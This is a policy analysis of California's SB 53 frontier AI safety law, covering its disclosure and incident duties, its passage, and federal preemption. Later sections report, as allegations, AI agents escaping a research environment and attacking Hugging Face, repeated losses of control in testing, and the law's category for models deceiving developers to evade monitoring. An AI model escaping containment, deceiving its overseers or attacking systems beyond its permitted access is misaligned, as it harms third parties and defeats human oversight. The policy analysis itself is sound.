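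Opponents outside the Legislature still raised the older objections. OpenAI warned Newsom in a letter that the bill would create duplicative and burdensome requirements across state, federal and international rules, according to Industry Insider — California. It also argued that AI developers should have to follow only federal standards. With the federal reporting duties gone, the duplication argument was weaker than it had been against SB 1047.

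Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Reuters that the biggest danger of SB 53 was the precedent it set for states, rather than the federal government, to take the lead. He predicted "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to navigate. His firm also suggested that some California bills might violate constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. Neither argument depends on federal action on AI safety, so the revocation did little to weaken either.

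The revocation may therefore have affected the opponents' case more than the supporters'. It would have been awkward to tell a Democratic Legislature in 2025 that federal oversight was on its way. But the opponents never explained why they dropped that argument, and SB 53 was also a much milder bill. The Hill noted that several prominent California Democrats in Congress had objected to SB 1047, while SB 53 was better received. Some supporters shared the opponents' concern about a patchwork of state rules. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, praised the law on the day Newsom signed it and said that federal standards "remain essential" to avoid such a patchwork.

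## Does SB 53 replace the reporting that the federal order required?

SB 53 restores some of the reporting that Executive Order 14110 required, but California will usually learn about a new model much later than the federal government would have. Large developers must again describe how they test and secure their models, and most of that description is now public. No developer has to tell the state that it is training a model or that it owns a large computing cluster. The law also adds duties that the order did not include, such as reporting accidents.

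Under *SB 53* as enacted (California Legislature, 2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model above the compute threshold, and compute used for later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The revenue test for a "large frontier developer" uses the previous calendar year's revenue and includes affiliates. Most of the duties fall on large developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that there were about five to eight of these, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

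### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk, on its website. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. The plan must also address models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around human oversight. The company must review the plan every year and, if it makes a significant change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

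The Legislature did not say how good the plan must be. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But a large developer must comply with whatever it publishes, so each company partly writes its own legal duties. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because precise promises carry more legal risk.

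The second public document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in the model card or system card, the technical description that many already publish with a model.

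Companies may black out trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

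### What developers must tell the state

Developers often use a powerful model themselves before releasing it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to OES in writing.

This is the SB 53 duty most like the quarterly reporting that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. But Commerce would have written the questions and set deadlines for correcting incomplete answers. OES gets the company's own summary, and SB 53 sets out no procedure for follow-up questions. This provision also does not require a company to assess anything. Any obligation to do so comes from the company's own framework.

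Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognizes four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
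4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police rather than OES. Members of the public can also report incidents.

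Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell OES under this provision. Executive Order 14110 had much the same gap, because companies had to report how they protected their weights but not whether someone had stolen them.

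### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Covered employees are those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

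Employees who sue have a fairly strong position. They must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

The San Francisco Public Press criticized how few people the law protects, since its definition leaves out contractors, board members and most junior and mid-level staff. Sunny Gandhi, whose group co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that wider protection could have been used unfairly against companies and put their trade secrets at risk. Employees can report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, and they need only reasonable cause, not proof, so the newspaper was too harsh in saying that the law does not protect them before harm occurs. But the danger must be catastrophic as the law defines it, and few employees will be confident that it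 is.

SB 53 also helps employees outside its definition of "covered employee." It expressly preserves their protection under California's general law on reporting illegal acts, and it makes breaking a published framework illegal for large developers. An ordinary engineer who reports a broken safety promise should therefore have some protection too.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a forbidden statement or fail to follow their own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but they aren't named in the penalty section.

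### What came back and what is still missing

| Subject | Under the federal order | Under SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs | Companies reported them to Commerce when asked | No duty | Still lost |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report their existence, location and power | No duty | Still lost |
| Who owns and holds the model weights | Companies reported it to Commerce | No duty | Still lost |
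| Protection of the weights | Companies reported their measures | Large developers publish their general approach | Partly restored |
| Safety test results | Companies reported the results of any red-team tests | Large developers publish summaries at release and send OES summaries on internal use | Partly restored |
| Specialized biological models | A much lower compute threshold applied | No separate threshold | Still lost |
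| Safety plan | None required | Large developers must publish one and follow it | New |
| Accidents | Not listed | Frontier developers must report the most serious kinds | New |
| Whistleblowers | No protection | Protection for safety staff | New |

The missing reports would have given officials early warning. With advance notice of a large training run, officials could have asked about security before the model had finished weights to steal. Reports on computing clusters could have revealed companies that nobody yet thought of as frontier developers, because a company needs the computers before it can train the model.

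The revenue test leaves another gap, because a startup can spend its investors' money on a frontier model while earning very little. Executive Order 14110 had no revenue test, so Commerce could have asked that startup about its security and test results. Under SB 53, the startup must report critical incidents, but it has to publish only basic facts about its model when releasing it.

These losses are smaller if one compares SB 53 with the single survey that Commerce actually sent out, rather than with the order's text.

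### One developer at three dates

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. The smallest cluster that required federal reporting would take about 35 days to do this at full theoretical speed, or about 15 weeks at a third of that speed. Apart from laws that apply to every business, the developer would have had the following obligations.

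| Date | To the federal government | To California | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Answers to the January 2024 survey, if Commerce had sent it one, but apparently no regular updates | Nothing | Nothing |
| March 2025 | Nothing, unless Commerce sent a new survey | Nothing | Nothing |
| February 2026 | Nothing, unless Commerce sent a new survey | Summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, and reports of critical incidents | A safety framework, and a transparency report if it released the model |

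By November 2024, the developer might already have told Commerce about the training run, because the January survey covered plans. If the developer had made the plan later in the year, it probably had no duty to report it until Commerce asked again. The proposed quarterly reports would have covered such plans.

By March 2025, the federal order had been revoked and SB 53 was still a bill, so a developer could have trained and released a model without reporting anything about its safety to the federal government or to California.

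In February 2026, the same developer had more legal obligations than on either earlier date, and the Attorney General could sue if it failed to meet them. It would also have needed an internal channel for whistleblowers. But if it began training a model that month and planned to release it in October, California might receive no information about that model until October, unless the company used it internally first and assessed the risk. A single violation would cost the company at most $1 million, or 0.05 percent of its yearly revenue.

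### When a federal report counts

The federal equivalence clause lets OES accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident reporting rules. To do this, OES would adopt a regulation naming the federal document. The document must set reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

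A developer that wants to use the federal standard must tell OES. It then complies with the state's incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and it violates SB 53 if it doesn't. Because guidance documents qualify, a voluntary federal guideline could become compulsory for a company that chose it. If the federal standard later stops meeting the conditions, OES must withdraw its approval.

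This only partly answers the worry about duplication. A developer that used the clause could write one incident report where it might otherwise have needed two. It would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports, send OES its summaries on internal use and protect its whistleblowers. It could also face enforcement by both governments over the same failure.

The clause covers only American federal documents on incidents. Brookings described it too broadly when it gave the European Union's AI Act as an example of a comparable "federal" standard.

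Executive Order 14110 would probably not have qualified either, because it didn't list accidents among the things companies had to report. The order and SB 53 overlap most in testing and security, which the clause doesn't cover. If the order had survived, a developer might have had to describe the same tests in both a confidential federal report and a public state one.

The clause could also leave California officials dependent on the federal government to learn about incidents. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to the state, so OES could accept a federal system and then stop receiving incident reports from the companies that use it.

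SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Each year, beginning by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

Congress has not yet given OES an obvious standard to adopt. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026. That left agency rules, guidance and older laws as possible sources. CAISI's model-testing agreements are a poor fit because they are voluntary and concern evaluation more than accidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* noted that state laws such as SB 53 are inspiring a possible federal bill. If Congress copied SB 53's incident rules,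 OES could accept the federal version fairly easily.

### The law's first year

The first official figures are not due until January 2027, when OES must begin sending the Legislature and the governor yearly anonymized reports that combine information from the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must begin similar yearly reports on whistleblowers at the same time.

Safety frameworks existed before 2026, but according to the law's findings, not every developer was reporting in enough detail. How much detail to expect was still an open question in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined how California should put SB 53 into practice. Scott Singer, also a lead writer of the working group's report, led the project. A harsher forum post that month, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), complained that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate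 threats and leave out important information.

An attack in July 2026 tested the incident rules. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

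The state said this attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That follows from the law's definitions if nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The strongest argument for reporting it would have been that the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. But such deception must be reported only if it also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and officials evidently didn't think this attack met that test.

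Executive Order 14110 would not have guaranteed a prompt report either. Under Commerce's proposed rule, officials might have learned of the attack from a quarterly answer about the model's safety, possibly months later. But they would probably have known beforehand that OpenAI was training the models, and could have asked how it planned to contain them.

The attack changed the politics of the law. In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A year earlier, it had warned Newsom that the bill was duplicative and burdensome. On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order asking state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors working inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. California also has two new laws on AI auditors,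 but neither requires developers to hire one, according to Moses.

Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena. Bonta sued on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that OpenAI was also alleged to have answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

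These are allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, Barmann reported. Pusateri also said the company would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. These could be breaches of SB 53 if the statements concerned catastrophic risk or the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. An unfair competition claim can also rest on a breach of another law. Bonta probably relied on the older laws because they offer stronger remedies. He wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its risky practices, and SB 53 provides only civil penalties for breaches of its safety and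 reporting duties.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted a problem of this kind. It warned that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the OpenAI case, Bonta's investigation followed a public attack on another company. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had warned OES about the earlier losses of control in its confidential summaries. If it had, it is a little surprising that the Attorney General had to fight so hard for the details. In November, Ziosi et al.'s Carnegie report concluded that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

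### Security-sensitive information in a state agency

OES can probably keep the information secret. It must protect the internal-use summaries from unauthorized access and share them only with staff who have a specific need for them. The California Public Records Act, which lets the public request government documents, does not apply to those summaries, incident reports or covered employees' reports. The Defense Production Act similarly protected the answers companies gave Commerce.

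The information is harder for OES to use. If a developer reported in a summary that its model can find previously unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations, a federal agency could compare that with intelligence about which foreign hackers are looking for such flaws, and with classified tests of other models. OES is unlikely to have routine access to either. It also gets less information, because the developer decides what goes into the summary. The right to redact sensitive passages applies only to published documents, but a developer can leave details out of a summary.

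The state also has fewer ways to act than the federal government. SB 53 doesn't let OES stop a company from using or releasing a dangerous model, so California would have to persuade the company, warn those at risk or go to court. The federal government can use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026, and could also order an intelligence agency to investigate a foreign theft.

For some purposes, though, it makes sense to send reports to a state emergency agency. If a model made attacks on hospitals or water systems more likely, state and local officials would have to handle many of the consequences. They could check backup systems and prepare emergency crews without knowing exactly how the model worked. Commerce had no comparable role in local emergencies.

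California has been adding technical staff. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report, now works at OES. Federal expertise is also limited, by CAISI's small budget, but CAISI tests models itself, while OES mostly reads what companies send it.

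SB 53 allows OES and the Attorney General to share incident reports and covered employees' reports with the federal government, but doesn't require them to. Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Sharing could give federal agencies information they no longer ask companies for. A state law can't make federal officials share information in return.

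## Would SB 53 have become law if the federal order had stood?

SB 53 would probably have become law even if the federal order had stood. The Legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024 while Executive Order 14110 was in force, so it was Newsom who changed course between the two years. By September 2025 he had a report from experts he had chosen, a bill with much lighter duties, and amendments his administration had helped negotiate. Those changes explain fairly well why he signed, even without the revocation.

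The answer depends partly on how the order would have survived. In the simplest scenario, Trump takes office but leaves Biden's order in place, and everything else happens as it did. The order would probably also have survived if Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election, but so much else would have been different that it would be hard to isolate the order's effect.

### Newsom's objections and the second bill

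Newsom gave three main reasons for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 met them unevenly.

| Newsom's objection in 2024 | What SB 53 did about it | Did it meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models | Kept the 10^26 threshold, added a revenue test, and told the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year | Hardly |
| It applied strict standards without considering how people used a model | Dropped the safety standards and required disclosure, still without regard to use | Partly |
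| It had no empirical basis | Followed much of the working group's report | Yes |

If Newsom had applied his first objection to SB 1047 strictly, he would have vetoed SB 53 too, because neither bill would have covered a small company with a dangerous specialized model. He may have thought a disclosure law was less likely to give the public a false sense of security, but he did not make that distinction in 2024.

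The burden on companies probably mattered more than the veto message suggested. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that when Wiener announced the July amendments, he ended one message with "No liability". SB 53 does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause, and its penalties are far smaller. If a developer spent $1 billion on computing for a model, a first violation that caused harm could have cost it $100 million under SB 1047, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

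### From one sentence to a narrow law

Wiener's bill went through seven rounds of amendment, according to LegiScan. These were the main stages:

| Version | What it contained |
|---|---|
| 7 January | A statement of intent |
| 27 February | Whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster |
| 8 July | Published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports, for any developer above the compute threshold |
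| 17 July | A revenue threshold of $100 million, and yearly outside audits from 2030 |
| 2 September | No audits, and a revenue threshold of $500 million |
| 5 September | A maximum penalty of $1 million, down from $10 million; no whistleblower protection for contractors; basic disclosure duties for smaller frontier developers |

The dates fit the working group's influence on SB 53 much better than the revocation's. Wiener's first detailed text came five weeks after Trump revoked the order, but that text did not restore the reports the order had required. In July, he added requirements to disclose safety information, more than five months after the revocation but only three weeks after the working group published its final report.

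The September versions also made several less obvious cuts. The July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but the final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. The Attorney General lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers. Companies no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, and instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also noted a new ban on local regulation of frontier models, which prevents a patchwork of city and county rules.

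Although some changes after July weakened the bill, one broadened its definition of a catastrophe. The July text set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the threshold for deaths or injuries to more than 50.

In their summary of the 2 September version, Assembly staff also mention a duty for operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers. The bill almost certainly contained no such duty. The duty is missing from the same summary's list of major provisions and from the July description of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the committee didn't list it among the later cuts. SB 1047 had a similar duty, so staff probably reused a line about that older bill.

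Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators on 11 September that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener also said he had worked with the administration. The administration's involvement is probably the best evidence of why Newsom signed, because his staff could ask for changes before the bill reached him.

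It is less clear who asked for which cut. The San Francisco Public Press reported that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over the whistleblower protections, and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group. When the newspaper asked who was involved in the late amendments, a spokesperson for Wiener said the office was "unable to answer these questions".

### The votes

| Vote | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
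|---|---|---|
| First Senate vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Senate vote on the Assembly's changes | 30–9 | 29–8 |

The Senate's 37–0 vote is a poor measure of support for the law that Newsom signed. Senators cast it on 28 May, when the bill contained only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. They first voted on the transparency duties in September, when eight of them voted no.

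In the final Senate votes, about 77 percent of the senators who voted supported SB 1047 in 2024, and 78 percent supported SB 53 in 2025. If the revocation had persuaded many senators that California needed a frontier AI law, support would probably have risen more, especially since SB 53 was the milder bill.

SB 53 won 11 more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had, and fewer than half as many members voted against it. (The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) gave senators an early count of the Assembly vote, 45–7.) The revocation might have moved some of those members, but SB 53 was also a weaker bill and drew less opposition from industry. In any case, SB 1047 had passed the Assembly without those extra votes.

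### Supporters and opponents

SB 1047 divided the AI industry and the Democratic Party. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists Anthropic, Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety and the Los Angeles Times editorial board as supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi as opponents. LAist also names Google, the startup incubator Y Combinator and Fei-Fei Li as opponents. The San Francisco Public Press counts 165 industry opponents.

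Far fewer groups opposed SB 53. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee received no opposition in time for its hearing. In September, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed 48 supporters and eight opponents. The supporters included the state's labor federation, the University of California, the California Democratic Party and many small AI safety groups. All eight opponents were business or trade associations, and none was an AI developer.

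Large developers still had objections, however. At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that companies were still pushing back, but mostly in Wiener's office and not in public. Their complaints had moved from liability to paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws.

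According to the San Francisco Public Press, Wiener wrote to several AI companies after the working group's report came out, asking how to improve the bill. Anthropic gave his office what a spokesperson called "technical assistance" and later endorsed the bill.

Anthropic supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, and OpenAI objected to both, so the revocation doesn't explain the positions of the two best-known developers. Li opposed SB 1047 and then helped lead the working group, whose recommendations resembled much of what Newsom had vetoed. Her role made it harder for opponents to argue that only people alarmed about AI wanted such a law, and it would have done so even if Biden's order had survived.

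### Newsom's own position

Newsom knew before Trump took office that the federal order would probably be revoked. The Markup (2024) reported in November that he was calling a special session of the Legislature to "Trump-proof" California. AI safeguards were not initially part of the plan, although Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order immediately. This is modest evidence that Newsom did not regard the order's loss as an emergency, but the session was meant to prepare for legal battles with Trump, so AI might have been left for the regular session even if he did.

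Newsom had other political reasons to sign in 2025. He was considering a run for president in 2028, and the Times of San Diego (2025) noted that SB 53 strengthened his record on AI while Trump and other Republicans were presenting themselves as leaders on the subject. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, praised Newsom's "fantastic leadership". Transformer cited polls showing that most of Newsom's Democratic constituents did not trust AI developers to regulate themselves, and noted that his wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, supported AI regulation.

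Newsom also had political reasons for another veto. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, a children's media advocacy group, said Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and longtime ally of the governor, might have persuaded him that SB 53 was too much like SB 1047.

Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had recently left a job advising the Trump White House on AI, told Transformer in early September that he was about 75 percent confident SB 53 would become law that month. The federal order had been revoked more than seven months earlier, so he did not think its absence made the bill certain to become law.

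Newsom's rivalry with Trump may well have made signing SB 53 more attractive, but that rivalry covered far more than AI. On AI itself, the threatened ban on state laws was a much more recent grievance than Trump's revocation of the order in January.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence that the revocation helped SB 53 become law could include a memo from the governor's office showing that it changed his decision on the bill. It could also include a legislator who opposed SB 1047 because federal officials were already acting, then voted for SB 53 because those officials had stopped. An amendment that copied a duty from Biden's order, with a note explaining why, would show that the revocation affected the bill's contents.

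There seems to be no public evidence that the revocation changed any of the decisions that made SB 53 law, and nobody who made those decisions appears to have said that it did. At the September hearing, no witness or legislator mentioned Executive Order 14110. Wiener said a single federal rule would be ideal, but he didn't expect one soon because Congress had yet to agree on something as simple as data privacy. Newsom didn't mention the order either when he signed the bill.

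Ball doubted that SB 53 would ease most people's worries about AI but thought it could still be worth doing. Transformer linked this view to the lack of coherent federal leadership. That brings Ball closer than most to connecting support for the bill with the order's revocation, but he did not mention the order and had no vote on the bill.

The public record is incomplete. When the San Francisco Public Press asked for legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but withheld any direct communications with Wiener and his staff. Private conversations with the governor's office could also have covered the revocation. Still, Wiener and Newsom rarely mentioned the order in public, even though blaming Trump would have carried little political risk with most California Democrats. This suggests that the revocation was not a major factor for them.

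### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, before Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53. The SB 1047 veto and the report from Newsom's experts were both specific to California, so they can't fully explain why states were acting on frontier AI in 2025. A national factor probably contributed too.

The revocation may help explain why California and New York both passed AI safety laws. But both states were also dealing with a deadlocked Congress, rapidly improving models and a national campaign for such laws. New York's lawmakers could also borrow from California's SB 1047, and MultiState noted that the RAISE Act, like that bill, covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. Because the revocation affected both states at once, comparing them can't separate its effect from those of the other causes. California's 2024 vote is a better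 test, since the Legislature passed SB 1047 before the revocation.

The two laws also influenced each other. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) predicted that it might inspire other states. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political committee funded partly by OpenAI's president, then lobbied New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to bring the RAISE Act into line with SB 53. Hochul sent lawmakers a draft that replaced their whole text with wording taken almost entirely from the California law. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the bill's sponsors kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability, and Hochul signed the act in December 2025. Her signature is therefore better evidence of the appeal of California's compromise than of the federal order's influence.

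### How the law might have been different

The federal order could more easily have changed what SB 53 required than whether it passed. On 11 August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement with NIST, so it might have avoided most of the state's requirements.

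Newsom and Wiener did not go nearly that far. SB 53 lets a federal standard replace only the state's incident-reporting rules. But if Commerce had been collecting quarterly reports on training, security and test results, OpenAI could have pointed to a mandatory federal system that covered much of what SB 53 covers. Newsom's administration might then have asked for a broader exemption, or for the bill's quarterly summaries to be removed.

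A Harris victory would have increased the pressure on Newsom to leave AI regulation to Washington. He and the president would have belonged to the same party, and the California Democrats in Congress who had already asked him to do this could have asked again.

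## Does federal inaction justify state action when Washington opposes regulation?

A federal gap is a good reason for a state to act only if the state's law would do some good at a reasonable cost. Supporters of SB 53 tended to point to the gap and leave the rest of the argument unstated. In full, it has four premises:

1. Frontier AI poses risks serious enough to need public oversight.
2. No federal duty provides that oversight.
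3. A state can provide it competently.
4. The benefits outweigh the cost of having different rules in different states.

Federal inaction is only part of the case for state action. A person can agree that no federal rule exists and still oppose SB 53, perhaps because they doubt California can do the job or think differing state rules would be worse than no rules.

One can also object that there was no gap for states to fill. The Trump administration chose not to regulate frontier AI because it believed that lighter regulation would help American companies, so a state that regulates them anyway is working against a national policy.

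### Whether the risk needs oversight

In 2024 the best objection to this premise was that the science was immature. Events in 2026 weakened that objection, at least in Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, describes how Trump administration officials spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and mainly trying to stop state safety laws, then changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The model's hacking abilities were well beyond those of earlier models, and senior officials began to discuss compulsory licensing, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

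Members of Congress who want to override state law now accept the premise too. In July, six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a frontier AI bill that would have displaced much of SB 53. One of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said an AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," she said in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan).

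A skeptic can accept the risk but doubt that disclosure reduces it, because a published safety plan doesn't stop a cyberattack. Supporters usually reply that officials and researchers can't judge a company's precautions without seeing them, which is a fair defense of disclosure as a first step. But if the danger is as great as Houchin and Bullock think, it is a reason to pass a much stronger law than SB 53.

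### A gap left on purpose

Trump stated the case against state regulation most fully in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. He says AI companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation" and that "excessive State regulation thwarts this imperative". On this view, revoking Biden's order in January 2025 was a decision about how much regulation the country should have, and a state that then imposes its own rules replaces the president's judgment with its own. Because companies sell the same models everywhere, California would be making that decision for the whole country, including people in other states who did not elect its legislators.

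The usual reply is that Congress makes federal law, not the president. Trump could end a federal reporting duty alone because Biden had created it alone, but he could not forbid the states to create one. He seems to have recognized this. The December order says his administration must "act with the Congress" to get a national standard, and it describes what he wants done "until such a national standard exists". This wording implies that there was no national standard for SB 53 to contradict.

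This reply is strong legally but weaker politically. California may regulate where the president would prefer that nobody did, but it is then claiming that Washington made a mistake, not simply finishing a job that Washington neglected. It needs to support that claim with arguments about the risk, the state's competence and the cost, because the lack of a federal rule shows only that a state law would not repeat or conflict with one.

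The objection also assumes that the administration has a steady policy of leaving frontier developers alone. That assumption has been hard to defend since June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's most capable models. Bullock argued that officials had improvised, using powers not designed for AI and giving the company no due process. A state disclosure law is mild by comparison. But the episode also complicates the case for SB 53, because it shows that the federal government will sometimes act forcefully without any new law.

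### What it takes to displace a state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme when it conflicts with state law. Federal law includes statutes, treaties and the regulations that agencies issue under authority from Congress. An executive order that only tells agencies what to do cannot override state law. The law firm ZwillGen told companies in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws would stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acted.

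Congress could preempt SB 53 by saying so in a statute. A federal statute could also preempt it implicitly if a company could not obey both laws, if the state law obstructed what Congress was trying to achieve, or if Congress had regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. None of these applied when Newsom signed SB 53, because Congress had passed no law on frontier AI.

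An agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it. It would normally have to propose a rule, take public comments and give reasons that could survive a lawsuit.

Courts sometimes treat a deliberate federal decision not to regulate as preempting state law, but they want evidence that the decision was meant to bind the states. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards on motorboat propellers and decided against it. The Supreme Court still allowed an Illinois lawsuit over an unguarded propeller, because deciding not to require guards was different from forbidding states to require them. Opponents of state action might cite the revocation of Biden's order, but it is a weaker basis for preemption than the Coast Guard's decision, since Trump gave no specific reason for the revocation and did not address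 state law.

The federal government can also argue that a state law violates the Constitution directly. Courts have long held that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce too heavily. Two Supreme Court cases about California pork laws show how much depends on whether Congress has acted. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court struck down a California restriction on selling certain pork because a federal statute barred states from adding to federal slaughterhouse rules. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), where no federal statute barred the state's law, the Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork eaten there came from other states.

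SB 53 looks more like the law in the second case. It applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and Congress has not told states to stay out.

### The moratorium

Congress has had one clear chance to make the absence of federal rules national policy. The ten-year moratorium in the House's 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most laws written specifically for AI and, according to Bullock, replaced them with "essentially nothing". On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the moratorium's opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans.

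About three months before Newsom signed SB 53, almost all senators rejected a proposal to keep states from regulating AI for a decade. Their refusal is the best evidence against the idea that the bill defies a settled national decision.

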